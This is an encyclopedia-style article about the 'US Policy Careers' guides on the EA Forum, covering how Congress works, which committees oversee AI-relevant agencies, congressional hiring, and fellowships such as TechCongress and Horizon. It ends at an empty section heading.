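# The "US Policy Careers" posts on working in Congress, policy master's degrees and Washington careers

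## What the series is, who it was written for and how it was received

US Policy Careers is a pseudonymous account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Between 2021 and 2023 it published long, practical guides to working on federal policy in Washington, DC. Its two-part guides cover jobs in Congress and policy master's degrees. These are professional degrees in public policy, public administration, international affairs or security studies, and they usually take two years. Companion posts cover think tanks, fellowships, internships, law school and the situation of foreign nationals.

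Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many focus on a few causes, such as risks from artificial intelligence, pandemics, the treatment of farmed animals and global poverty. The EA Forum is the movement's public discussion site, where readers comment and vote on posts. An account's karma is the total of the votes it has received.

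The series rests on the premise that the US government matters a great deal to all of these causes, because it funds research, regulates companies and pays for foreign aid. The Congress guide says it is plausible that one capable staffer, with good timing, might redirect tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars of federal spending, though it presents this as a scenario without a worked example. The other motive is career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, credentials and contacts that make later jobs easier to get and do well. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with roots in the same movement, also counts flexibility as career capital, because a person who becomes closely identified with one party or set of issues has fewer jobs to move to next.

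The series refers throughout to three kinds of employer: Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Congress, known in Washington as "the Hill" after Capitol Hill, writes the laws, decides what the government may spend and supervises the agencies. Its policy staff mostly work either in the personal office of one Senator or Representative or for a committee. The executive branch, by far the largest of the three, consists of the president's offices and the departments and agencies that carry out the laws, from the Department of Defense to the National Science Foundation. Think tanks are research organisations outside government that try to influence policy, and Washington has more than a hundred of them. People move among all three, a point that Part 1 of *US Policy Master's Degrees* emphasises. Congress asks for formal credentials less often than the other two, so a staffer without a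 graduate degree may do well there and then find it hard to leave for an agency.

### The posts and their dates

Only part of the series dates from 2023, though readers often date all of it to that year. AI Safety Fundamentals' *US AI policy careers*, a reading list on the blog of the course provider BlueDot Impact, dates the Congress and think tank guides to 2021 and the guides for foreign nationals and law school applicants to 2022. The list has only "Under construction" in place of a master's guide, which fits a later date for the two master's posts. 80,000 Hours published its own edition of them in August 2023, so the originals are probably from earlier that year, and from that summer at the latest. The internships guide dates from early 2023.

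| Guide | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Working in Congress, part 1 | 2021 | How Congress works, and which committees matter for AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and aid |
| Working in Congress, part 2 | 2021 | Personal fit, types of job, networking and applications |
| Working at a Washington think tank | 2021 | Kinds of think tank, what the work is like, how to get in |
| Working in US policy as a foreign national | 2022 | Immigration routes and the jobs open to non-citizens |
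| Law school | 2022 | Whether and when to go; a companion post deals with admissions and money |
| Congressional internships | Early 2023 | What interns do and how to apply |
| Policy master's degrees, part 1 | Probably 2023 | Reasons for and against the degree, timing, alternatives |
| Policy master's degrees, part 2 | Probably 2023 | Choice of programme, applications, funding |
| Database of policy fellowships | By 2023 | Programmes sortable by location, host institution and benefits |

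Advice for undergraduates, which usually appears beside these subjects, is now available as a guide on Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a separate website.

The two-year gap matters for anyone using the Congress posts, which date from just after the Democrats took both the Senate and the White House. The few members whom part 1 names as interested in AI, biodefence or animal protection led the caucuses (informal groups of members) on those subjects around that time.

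*Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* and its sequel, both from 2021, are easily confused with this set because of their similar names, but they are one attendee's notes from a series of talks. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative organised those talks with members of the movement living in Washington. In announcing the *US Policy Careers Speaker Series*, the initiative complained that people who accepted the value of policy work could rarely find out "how to get your foot in the policy door". The guides tried to provide that information in writing.

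US Policy Careers looks like a shared pen name, at least from 2022 on. Its account page gives no personal name, and the posts appear to have several writers. Someone who had worked on policy in Washington for several years wrote the Congress guide in the first person singular, while the think tank and master's guides use "we". An undergraduate who was then applying for internships wrote *Congressional Internships*, and people with experience on the Hill, including former interns, reviewed it. The master's guide nonetheless cites "our" guides to Congress and think tanks, and the account has answered readers' questions about the law school, internship and foreign-national guides as its own work.

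### Who the guides address

The Congress posts are written for effective altruists who are US citizens or permanent residents, and they assume that readers already accept the movement's priorities. They are meant to complement 80,000 Hours' career profile *Congressional staffing*, which makes the general case for the job. The posts explain things a newcomer would otherwise have to learn by talking to staffers, such as what the job titles mean, which committee controls which agency's funding, and how early to apply. Part 2 sorts its advice by career stage, from current students to people with doctorates or years of work experience.

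The later posts on master's degrees address a wider audience than the Congress posts. The Congress posts call the people consulted "EAs and non-EAs", while the master's posts call them "policy professionals" and largely drop the vocabulary of effective altruism. The master's posts are still meant for people aiming at the federal government, and they say that much of the advice will not apply to state governments or other countries.

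### How the writers worked

The main guides all draw on the writers' own years in Washington, background reading, and conversations. The Congress author spoke to more than two dozen people with extensive congressional experience, and the master's writers spoke to a similar number of policy professionals. At least one policy specialist reviewed the Congress post's committee analysis for each cause, but many of these reviewers were unsure of details, and the author tells readers to check the analysis again before basing a decision on it. Around 15 effective altruists with relevant experience also gave their views on whether a staffer does more good through the job itself or through the career it leads to, and the author reported that they disagreed.

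Drawing on insiders is the right method for much of what the guides cover. Two dozen insiders can establish well enough whether offices fill jobs by word of mouth, what a Legislative Correspondent does all day, or how a committee's hierarchy differs from a personal office's. Official documents would be a worse source for some of these questions.

The series is much weaker on odds and on cause and effect. The writers do not explain how they chose the people they talked to, and in the Congress posts many came from the community the guide was recruiting for. Such a sample is most likely to miss people who tried for a year to get onto the Hill and gave up. To its credit, the Congress guide quotes a former staffer who found colleagues there unpleasant and quit, but even this person "left for a great job".

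The master's guide also reports successes without the number of attempts. Its advice on bargaining over tuition, as it appears in 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, cites at least six students in one programme who negotiated more financial aid, with increases of 12.5 to 15 per cent. There is no record of how many asked and got nothing, so the examples show that bargaining can work but very little about how often it does.

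The guide to policy master's degrees uses more data than the post on working in Congress. It draws on federal personnel records showing how many employees at each pay grade hold advanced degrees, a survey of congressional staff, and test scores that applicants posted on the website GradCafe. It gives the test scores limited weight because they are voluntary self-reports. In a note on senior officials' education, it also acknowledges that the degrees may not have caused the officials' success, since able and well-supported people are more likely both to earn degrees and to succeed. The same caution applies to most of the guide's figures, because they describe who holds policy jobs now and don't show what a degree would change for a reader deciding whether to enrol.

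### Votes, comments and republication

The US Policy Careers account has 1,081 karma and 24 comments. The karma total covers everything the account has posted, including comments, and the Forum gives more weight to strong votes from users with high karma. The total reflects approval among regular users and doesn't measure how many people read any one guide.

Discussion under the posts was friendly but sparse. Part 1 of the Congress guide drew three comments, including thanks and a pointer to a post on executive branch work. Part 1 of the master's guide drew none. Under part 2 of the Congress guide, a reader asked for an equivalent on the British government. The author declined, saying that such a guide needs people who have worked in that system for several years and that at least five effective altruists with experience in or around Congress had helped with this one. Another Forum member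 later wrote a guide to working in the UK Parliament, and the Congress author added a link to it in part 1 for readers interested in British politics.

Other comments improved the guides or exposed gaps in them. A reader of the law school post pointed out that prospective students should try an edited court opinion from a casebook before a full-length original, and the account changed its links. Several non-citizens asked whether a congressional office would take them as interns or whether a security studies degree was a waste for someone without a clearance. Nobody in these exchanges challenged the guides' central claims. The serious disputes, over the value of the degree and over fellows paid by outside organisations, took place elsewhere.

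The master's guide probably reached more readers through 80,000 Hours, an established organisation, than through the Forum. 80,000 Hours (2023) merged the guide's two parts into one long page with nearly identical text, first published on 31 August according to the audio edition. The audio edition omits 96 footnotes, which gives some indication of how dense the guide is. The description of the method changed slightly, from "our personal experience" to the experience "of people working on policy in DC", but the evidence behind the advice was the same.

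AI Safety Fundamentals included the guides to Congress, think tanks and law school, and the guide for foreign nationals, in a reading list for people interested in AI policy. *List of masters programs in tech policy*, a Forum post aimed largely at students in Europe, recommended the guide for foreign nationals and a post on American master's degrees with a database of leading programmes.

### Emerging Tech Policy Careers

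By 2024 the usual recommendation had begun to change. Emerging Tech Policy Careers is a website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that also places technology specialists as fellows in government offices and think tanks. Its guide to personal fit for policy work is marked as last updated on 15 January 2024. In March of that year Andy Masley, the director of EA DC, the movement's Washington group, listed three resources in *Resources on US policy careers*. He described the Horizon site as new and gave it the most space, and he did not include the Forum series.

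As Masley described it, the site covered nearly the same subjects as the series: Congress, think tanks, policy master's degrees, law school, internships, advice for undergraduates, and a database of more than 50 fellowships. It also had material the series lacked, such as profiles of individual federal agencies. Masley (2025) reported in *Additional resources on US policy careers* that the site had since expanded to cover the intelligence agencies, international bodies, state-level policy, political campaigns, and practical advice on résumés and cover letters. On 10 September 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals put a note at the top of its own list calling the site a better alternative. The 80,000 Hours job board lists the site as a resource for US policy careers, and *The US AI policy landscape* links to its page on networking.

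The site may have grown out of the posts, which cover similar ground. But neither the account's page nor Masley's lists describe it as their successor or give the two a common author, and any group writing for people who want federal technology jobs would cover much the same employers and degrees. People who advise newcomers switched from the posts to the site within about two years, most likely because an organisation with staff can keep its pages current, for example by revising a page on Congress after each election.

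Nobody has published a count of how many readers of the series applied for policy jobs or got one. The Congress and master's guides both asked interested readers to fill in a form so that the writers could connect them with others or help with applications, and Emerging Tech Policy Careers has its own form for matching people with openings. These forms could have been used to attempt a count, but showing the series' effect would also require a comparison group, since someone who read two long posts on congressional hiring to the end would quite likely have applied anyway.

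## Where influence lies in Congress and what its staff do

Part 1 of the Congress guide describes four ways for a staffer to affect policy: legislation, appropriations, oversight and "amplification". Its example of important legislation is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which created a programme to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. Appropriations laws fund agencies, usually for one year at a time. Oversight uses hearings, letters, reporting requirements and subpoenas to check that agencies obey the law and spend the money as Congress intended. Amplification uses the press coverage that members of Congress attract. A hearing can embarrass a company or bring a neglected subject into public debate even if no law follows.

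A hypothetical example in the guide shows how the first three work together. One law permits the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to spend $500 million on AI safety, and a separate law provides the money. A committee later requests documents to find out how the NSF spent it.

Legislation is the best known of the four and probably the least dependable. By the guide's figures, about 15 per cent of the bills that members introduce pass a chamber and 10 per cent or fewer become law, and some of those only rename post offices. The low rate is partly misleading, because members introduce many bills only to send a message and the text of a failed bill often reappears inside a larger one that Congress has to pass. *The US AI policy landscape* gives an example of a larger bill being used this way. In the summer of 2025, a staffer who wanted to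 affect state AI laws had to work on a budget bill, because the House had passed one in May containing a ten-year ban on such laws. The Senate considered a narrower version, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### Why members rely on staff

According to the guide, staff have influence mainly because members lack time. It estimates that members spend about a quarter of their time on policy and delegate heavily. The estimate comes from a 2012 survey in which House members said policy took up 35 per cent of their time in Washington and 12 per cent in their districts. Members spend about half their time in each place, so the average is roughly 24 per cent. The data are old, self-reported and limited to the House, though there is little reason to think members have become less busy since.

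The evidence that congressional staff do the work is stronger than the evidence that they decide its direction. In its profile of the job, 80,000 Hours quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 per cent of the detailed drafting and negotiating of bills. It also cites a 2015 dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, who found that even junior staff develop ideas and present them to their member. Individual careers offer similar evidence. Tim Westmoreland, who worked for Representative Henry Waxman, learned from government scientists about an outbreak of deadly pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles, and in 1982 he put together the first congressional hearing on AIDS. But Waxman already chaired a health subcommittee and wanted his staff to look for such problems.

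Staff also have to find expertise. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staffers, cited by Kornberg and Kinsella (2023) in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, 81 per cent called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had. A staffer who already understands a technical subject therefore has expertise that colleagues want.

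The largest claims concern money. 80,000 Hours heard of several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee raised or lowered an agency's budget by about $100 million. This somewhat supports the Congress guide's scenario of redirected spending, but the 80,000 Hours profile drew on conversations with only four people, and it doesn't name the budgets or describe what would have happened without the staffer. The profile also cites a study which found that lobbyists who had once worked for a Senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that Senator left office. The study is good evidence that clients pay for access to a Senator, but it doesn't show whether a serving staffer can use the same access to pursue goals that the Senator doesn't share. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the research on staff influence is thin.

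### The three choices that shape a job

The post on working in Congress compares the institution to 535 small businesses, one for each member, but identifies three differences that matter almost everywhere: House or Senate, committee or personal office, and majority or minority party.

House personal offices are on average a third the size of Senate ones, so each person covers more subjects. A single House staffer may handle foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology. Representatives face election every two years and Senators every six, and much of the policy work House staff do is closer to publicity. Senators sit on about twice as many committees as Representatives, and one Senator can delay business that a Representative cannot. For these reasons, *The US AI policy landscape* advises that a Senate office usually matters more.

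Under House rules, however, a bill that crosses several committees' territory goes to all of them, while the Senate nearly always chooses one, according to the guide. Any House committee with a claim to the subject therefore has a part in the bill. This matters for AI, which falls under many committees.

About 25 per cent of congressional staff work for committees, according to the guide, based on 2015 data. Most of the rest work in personal offices, and around half of personal office staff are in the member's home state or district and do little policy work. Committee staff are more senior and better paid. They write much of the detail of legislation, cover fewer subjects and don't answer letters from constituents. In a House personal office, mail may take up 50 to 75 per cent of a new legislative staffer's day, according to a staff handbook quoted in the guide.

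Each committee has a chair from the majority party and a ranking member, who leads the minority. Nearly all committee staff work for either the majority or the minority. The majority decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and it can hire more staff. The minority has more power in the Senate than in the House, because the filibuster (extended debate that usually takes 60 votes to end) and "holds" by individual senators can stop a bill. On some committees the majority's advantage has grown. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can now issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent, according to the 18 May 2026 edition of a committee guide by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

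*The US AI policy landscape* gives three rules of thumb about influence: the Senate has more than the House, committees more than personal offices, and the majority more than the minority. These closely match the Congress guide's analysis, but they hold only when everything else is equal, which is rare. For instance, a committee chair's personal office may have more influence on AI than the staff of a committee that seldom deals with it.

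### From intern to Legislative Director

Most people start in a personal office. Interns answer phones, sort mail and give tours, and sometimes attend hearings and take notes. The lowest full-time job is Staff Assistant, which is mainly administrative work at the front desk. A Legislative Correspondent drafts replies to constituents, which requires working out the office's position on the issues they raise, and often helps with legislation.

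The Legislative Assistant (LA) ranks above them, handles several policy subjects, advises the member on them and can propose bills or letters. According to the guide, moving up from Staff Assistant to LA takes two to three years in the House and three to five in the Senate. People who start as Legislative Correspondents get there sooner, and House offices are more willing to hire beginners at that level. LAs report to a Legislative Director, who runs the office's policy work under the Chief of Staff.

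Committees have few junior jobs. Their mid-level policy staff are called Professional Staff Members, or Counsel if they are lawyers. Many come from personal offices, particularly when their member becomes a chair. People with expertise from elsewhere can also enter at mid-level, some through fellowships. The Staff Director usually leads the staff, except on the appropriations committees, where the title is Clerk.

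These promotion times are the author's estimates and seem to describe people who stayed long enough to be promoted. The guide treats LA as the first level at which someone can hope for sustained direct impact, and says that interns and junior staff should expect mainly to build skills and a CV. *The US AI policy landscape* says the most important decisions about AI may come within three to five years. If so, a graduate who starts at the front desk of a Senate office could become an LA just as that period ends.

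### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that permits an agency to run a programme, often with a spending figure attached. The agency can't spend that sum until Congress provides it through an appropriation. The guide compares authorization to the size of a glass and appropriation to the water Congress pours into it. The comparison is slightly too simple, since appropriators can also provide more than the authorized amount or fund a programme whose authorization has lapsed.

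Congress funds federal agencies each year through the House and Senate appropriations committees, each of which has 12 subcommittees responsible for different groups of agencies. If Congress has not passed its funding bills by the start of the fiscal year in October, it must pass a stopgap bill or the affected agencies shut down. This process covers only about 35 per cent of federal spending. Most of the rest, such as Medicare, continues without an annual vote.

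The guide's worked example is the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill. It authorized $4.8 billion for AI at NSF over five years, an average of $0.96 billion a year. NSF had estimated its 2020 AI spending at $510 million, so full funding would have nearly doubled it. In the text of the law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9451*, the annual amount rises from $868 million in fiscal year 2021 to $1,055 million in 2025.

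Congress funds NSF through a few broad accounts, so the Act has no separate appropriation. The nearest measure is the agency's reported spending on AI, a category that may overlap with others. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2023 budget request, gives $702 million for 2021, which is 81 per cent of the authorized amount. The Act did not cause the rise from 2020, because Congress had settled the 2021 appropriations a few days before the Act became law. NSF's planned AI spending for 2024 was lower, at $636 million, according to the equivalent chapter of its 2026 request, also titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That was 63 per cent of the authorized amount, and further from the promised doubling than spending in 2021 had been.

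AI funding fell at other agencies as well as NSF. Government-wide funding for nondefence AI research fell from $3.12 billion in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Over the same year, funding for the national AI research institutes that NSF leads dropped from $118.5 million to $69 million, mostly because the Department of Agriculture contributed much less.

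NSF's whole budget shows an even wider gap. An earlier Congress authorized $17.8 billion for the agency in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for members and their staff. The president asked for $3.9 billion. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding. This was slightly less than half the authorized sum but more than twice the president's request. *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, also from the Congressional Research Service, found that all five agencies it covered received more than the president had requested. These figures fit the guide's advice to take appropriations seriously. An appropriations staffer who moved $100 million would have shifted only about 1 per cent of NSF's budget, but that sum is nearly a sixth of the agency's planned AI spending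 in 2024.

The guide barely discusses whether agencies spend the money they receive after Congress appropriates it. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported in April that NSF was making fewer awards than in past years. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, had made about 10,000, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in previous years. Awards can catch up before a fiscal year ends, so the money may still be spent, but the slower pace makes oversight more valuable to anyone who has just won an appropriation.

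### Finding the right committee for AI

The guide recommends choosing where to work by starting from a policy goal, identifying the agencies that would carry it out, and then looking up the committees responsible for those agencies. A committee's name may not reflect everything it oversees. For example, the agriculture committees had a large part in rewriting financial regulation after the 2008 crisis because they oversaw the agency that regulates futures trading, which had once mostly involved crops.

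For someone who wants more research on AI safety, the guide identifies three civilian agencies, which are NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and tests. The Department of Defense also funds a great deal of AI research. Each of these agencies depends on both an authorizing committee and an appropriations subcommittee.

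Export controls are meant to stop dangerous technology from spreading abroad. According to the guide, several departments share this work. The key office for AI chips is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides what American companies may sell to whom. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees have authority over the bureau. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee does not, though it sounds like the obvious choice.

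| Goal | Agency | Authorizing committees | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | NSF | House Science; Senate Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| AI standards and testing | NIST | House Science; House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| AI research at the Department of Energy | Department of Energy | House Science; Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Water |
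| Military AI research and testing | Department of Defense | House and Senate Armed Services | Defense |
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Commerce, Justice, Science |

The guide leaves appropriations out of its discussion of export controls, although it notes that more activity might need more money. Enforcing controls takes inspectors and analysts, and their budget is a political choice. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the president's request for 2026 included an extra $122 million for the bureau. Someone who cares about enforcement might do as much good on the subcommittee that handles that request as on either authorizing committee.

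Most of the 2021 guide's account of committee jurisdictions still holds. The Future of Life Institute lists NSF, NIST and the export bureau under essentially the same committees. The U.S. Senate's *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (2026) went to Senate Commerce, which is consistent with the guide.

The people and some of the institutions have changed. By May 2026 Republicans had replaced Democrats as chairs of every committee on the institute's list. Ted Cruz led Senate Commerce, Brian Babin House Science, Tim Scott Senate Banking and Brian Mast House Foreign Affairs. The guide names four co-chairs of the AI caucuses. Three of them, Senator Rob Portman and Representatives Anthony Gonzalez and Jerry McNerney, left Congress in January 2023. The fourth, Senator Martin Heinrich, is still in Congress and is now the senior Democrat on the energy committee. The new Congress that convenes in January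 2027 will reassign committee seats.

The most important newcomer among the agencies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, which tests advanced AI models. Neither the center nor its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, existed in 2021. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees have both advanced bills to establish such a body in law, and a more recent House bill, listed by Bill Sponsor as H.R. 8516, opens with a section on the center.

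The guide's map also omits the regulation of AI companies, a goal that now matters a great deal. In 2021 it covered research funding and international engagement, and included the judiciary committees only for immigration. Since then, Senate Judiciary has held hearings on AI oversight and taken up a proposal for licensing the most sophisticated systems. House Judiciary has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name, but that subcommittee deals mostly with copyright and patents.

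### Congress compared with other places to work

*The US AI policy landscape*, which 80,000 Hours first published in November 2025, lists the five kinds of institution that it guesses matter most for AI: the Executive Office of the President, federal departments and agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. The article numbers them in that order but doesn't argue that each is better than the next. It says that federal policy usually has greater potential impact than state policy and that more policy action now happens in the executive branch than in Congress.

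The White House compares well with other institutions because it can act within hours and steer the agencies with a staff of only about 2,000. But its jobs are among the hardest to get and often end with the administration. Departments have far more people and money, and decide what a law means in practice. States can act faster than Congress, though a federal law can override them. Think tanks have no formal power and depend on officials being willing to listen. Congress is slower than most of these, but only Congress can pass a national law or set the budget, and it hires people with fewer credentials. The Congress guide made much the same case in 2021, including the warning that power had been moving to the executive branch for decades.

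A newer overview, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, recommends specific committees to target. It includes Appropriations, which it calls more important for AI than people often realise, but omits House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, even though the same page describes chip export controls as central to American policy towards China. The Congress guide's method of starting from the agency would have led a reader to both omitted committees. The overview warns that such specific recommendations go out of date quickly.

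These comparisons don't show whether a staffer does more good in the job or through the career that follows. A committee aide working on next year's NSF budget plausibly has direct influence. For a Staff Assistant, nearly all the benefit is career capital, so the choice of office should depend more on training, contacts and the chance of promotion than on whether the member cares about AI.

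## Getting hired and building a career in Washington

Part 2 of the Congress guide divides the job search into four steps. Job seekers first judge whether the work would suit them, then identify which jobs they could get, talk to people who know Congress, and finally apply.

### Fit and eligibility

The guide also describes the drawbacks of working in Congress. When Congress is in session, staff can easily work 50 to 60 hours a week, and they may stay at the office late into the night when a deadline is close. They juggle several urgent tasks at once and cover many subjects without being expert in most of them. Pay is relatively low, nobody has long-term job security, and junior staff have little say in a formal, hierarchical workplace. Nearly every job is partisan, but to succeed, staff still have to work well with people they disagree with or dislike.

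The former staffer who left because of the culture described colleagues as idealistic and hard-working at best, and at worst "uptight, cutthroat, not that smart, and narcissistic". One person's experience can't show how common such offices are. The guide links to surveys of more than 1,400 congressional staff about their working lives, which would be better evidence, but reports none of the results.

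The guide mainly recommends a low-commitment trial of working in Congress, through an internship for students and recent graduates or a fellowship for people further into their careers. An internship is an imperfect test, though, because interns usually go home at a normal hour and spend much of the day on phones and mail. The guide also warns that people who dislike Congress may still be suited to policy work. Federal agencies often offer narrower subjects, more expert colleagues, decent pay and more predictable hours.

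Most congressional hiring managers don't care about an applicant's degree subject or grades. Permanent residents can hold most congressional jobs, and some congressional offices accept international students as unpaid interns, while agencies almost always require citizenship. About 600 of more than 3,000 Senate staff hold a security clearance, many of them on the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees. The guide has no figure for the House. Being able to work without a clearance matters most to people who have used illegal drugs or have close contacts abroad, since investigators ask about both and the process can take more than a year.

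### Internships, networks and applications

Which jobs are open to someone depends on their career stage. Students can intern. Recent graduates can apply to be Staff Assistants or Legislative Correspondents, though many intern first, sometimes for only one to three months. People with several years' experience or an advanced degree can try for mid-level policy jobs, and outsiders who get them have often worked on policy in industry or at a think tank. The most senior jobs almost never go to newcomers, even those with long careers elsewhere.

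In a survey the guide cites, more than half of full-time congressional staff were former interns. Most of the junior staff who never interned had worked on their member's campaign or already knew someone. Even so, according to the guide, an internship rarely leads directly to a job offer, because interns far outnumber openings.

The companion guide to internships recommends applying widely and giving more weight to how well an office is run than to the member's interest in AI. Senate offices usually close summer applications in March and House offices in April. Competition is lighter in spring and autumn, and some universities run semesters in Washington that help students find internships. Pay has improved but remains modest. By 2021 Senate interns received about $2,000 a month, while the guide put the average rent for a two-bedroom apartment in Washington at around $1,700.

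Talking to people comes before applying because offices fill many jobs through internal mailing lists and word of mouth, without advertising them. Advertised jobs attract so many applicants that a candidate seldom gets an interview unless someone "flags" the application by recommending it to the hiring manager. The guide suggests starting with former staffers, lobbyists and think tank researchers. Current staffers can usually spare only 15 to 30 minutes, and they will be judging the candidate even when they have no vacancy. Good preparation includes reading the member's recent bills and thinking about any local ties to the state or district. The guide also advises checking in a month or two later, when a job may have opened.

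One anonymous congressional staffer wrote on the EA Forum that they spent about 20 hours a week for three months looking for a job, or roughly 260 hours, most of it networking. The job they got was never advertised. A contact mentioned it when the staffer asked about a different vacancy, and the offer came about a week later. The staffer had been a B student but had already interned for a congressional committee, and had parents who could pay the bills during unpaid internships and months of searching. Hiring through acquaintances is hardest on people without that support. As a partial answer, the guide points out that Congress allows universities and other outside organizations to fund interns.

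Applicants benefit from applying quickly and paying close attention to what the job involves. The guide advises applying within a day or two of the advertisement and sending a writing sample of no more than two pages. For a Staff Assistant, who deals with the public all day, a part-time job as a barista may count for more than excellent grades.

### Choosing a first job

The guide's central advice is to treat a first job as a way in, whether or not it relates to AI or another favoured cause. It says interns and junior staff should work for any office that will take them, and that a supportive boss matters too. One effective altruist who had worked in Congress told the author that impressing colleagues who like and respect you does more for an early career than joining the right committee.

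The guide gives the example of someone who knows something about tax but wants to work on AI. They should apply for any Legislative Assistant (LA) job that includes tax policy. Once hired, they can help the colleague who handles AI, and they are the obvious replacement when that colleague is promoted or leaves. Staff turnover is high, so the wait may be short. The guide also suggests using the first job to meet staff from the committees one hopes to join.

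For people who think the next few years matter most, the drawback is delay. 80,000 Hours warns that opportunities to change policy can open and close quickly, and it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion to a senior one takes so long. Working up from a Senate front desk is slow too. Delay is much less of a problem for the tax specialist, who starts as a legislative assistant and only has to wait for one colleague to move.

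Holding out for an AI job could take even longer. In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign ...* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Someone who had read the guide in 2021 and insisted on such a job would still have been looking. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is now recruiting what looks like the first, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January. Moran told Irwin that in every other office the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects. A generalist LA can grow into one of these mixed roles.

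The advice is sound for people who can enter at mid-level and for graduates with no quicker way in. Someone with technical expertise should first try for a fellowship or an AI job at a think tank, and turn to the general search if that fails.

The series advises undergraduates to get general experience before specialising, for example through internships at different kinds of institution, because a student without enough context may pick the wrong subject. It makes an exception for strong, self-directed researchers who find a neglected topic, such as cybersecurity standards for AI laboratories. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in congressional offices, published the opposite advice for engineers on its blog (TechCongress, 2026). In the post, Emmy Ly, a security engineer who interned there, tells them to find a niche early and commit to it. The two pieces of advice are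 for different readers, since an engineer already has a specialism to build on and most undergraduates don't.

### Party and the longer career

Party matters more than subject in a first job. If the members from an applicant's home state belong to the other party, the guide recommends giving up the local advantage and applying elsewhere, because even an internship shapes a person's contacts and references, and switching parties later is very hard.

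The undergraduate advice lists several ways to become associated with a party, including volunteering for a campaign, registering to vote with a party and donating a few dollars to a candidate. 80,000 Hours says that such ties effectively lock people into one party for many jobs and may exclude them from political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Parts of the series describe a smaller risk. According to the undergraduate advice, these signals fade, and according to the internship guide, a single placement with the other party does little harm, particularly for someone who grew up in the member's state. That seems right for one summer, which a candidate can explain as the best local opportunity, but several years with one party are harder to explain.

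Campaign work can also lead to a congressional job if the candidate wins, though the Congress guide describes this route as more haphazard than interning. Republicans with technical training may face less competition. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that Congress lacks technical talent in general, "but especially on the right".

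The companion posts urge students to spend at least one summer or semester in Washington, because contacts made there are the most useful for federal jobs. They treat a Washington career as a series of moves. Committee staff often go on to the White House or an agency, and think tanks that want to influence Congress prefer people who have interned in Congress. When their party loses power, many officials move to a think tank or government contractor until the party returns to power.

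### Congressional fellowships

A congressional fellowship is a temporary placement, usually for a year, in which an outside organisation pays the fellow's salary. The fellow is meant to work at about the level of a legislative assistant or a committee's professional staff. Offices have small budgets, so they compete for capable people who cost them nothing. TechCongress fellows received offers from more than seven offices on average, according to the guide, which lets them be choosier than other newcomers. That average covers only people who had won a place, and most of these programmes are highly selective.

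According to the guide, fellows spend the first months of the year learning how Congress works, some offices train them badly, and few bring about policy changes that would not have happened without them. The main benefit is a way into a permanent job. TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows and counts 35, roughly a quarter, who became full-time congressional staff. Five of the 35 came from the 2025 group of 14, including Connor Sandagata, who now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. A fellowship can take someone from outside Congress to an AI portfolio in about a year, which is much faster than starting at the front desk.

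The programme remains small. TechCongress (2025) hoped to recruit 20 people for 2026, and 16 started in January, split equally between the parties. TechCongress offered senior fellows in that group $96,720 a year and asked for at least eight years of work or postgraduate study (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). Early-career applicants for 2027 need two to six years' experience (TechCongress, *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*). Eligibility has narrowed. The series' fellowship database listed permanent residents and others with unrestricted permission to work as eligible, but America's Future (2026) lists US citizenship as a requirement for the 2027 programme.

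The fellowship that the database listed first has ended, according to a notice at the top of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving, set it up for people working on AI and biotechnology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, grew out of that fellowship. Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks, then funds them for up to two years in government or at a think tank. In 2023 most received $105,000 a year and junior fellows received $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

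Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which asks for donations to the institute, says that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is a looser measure than the TechCongress figure because it also counts jobs outside Congress.

### The dispute over who pays

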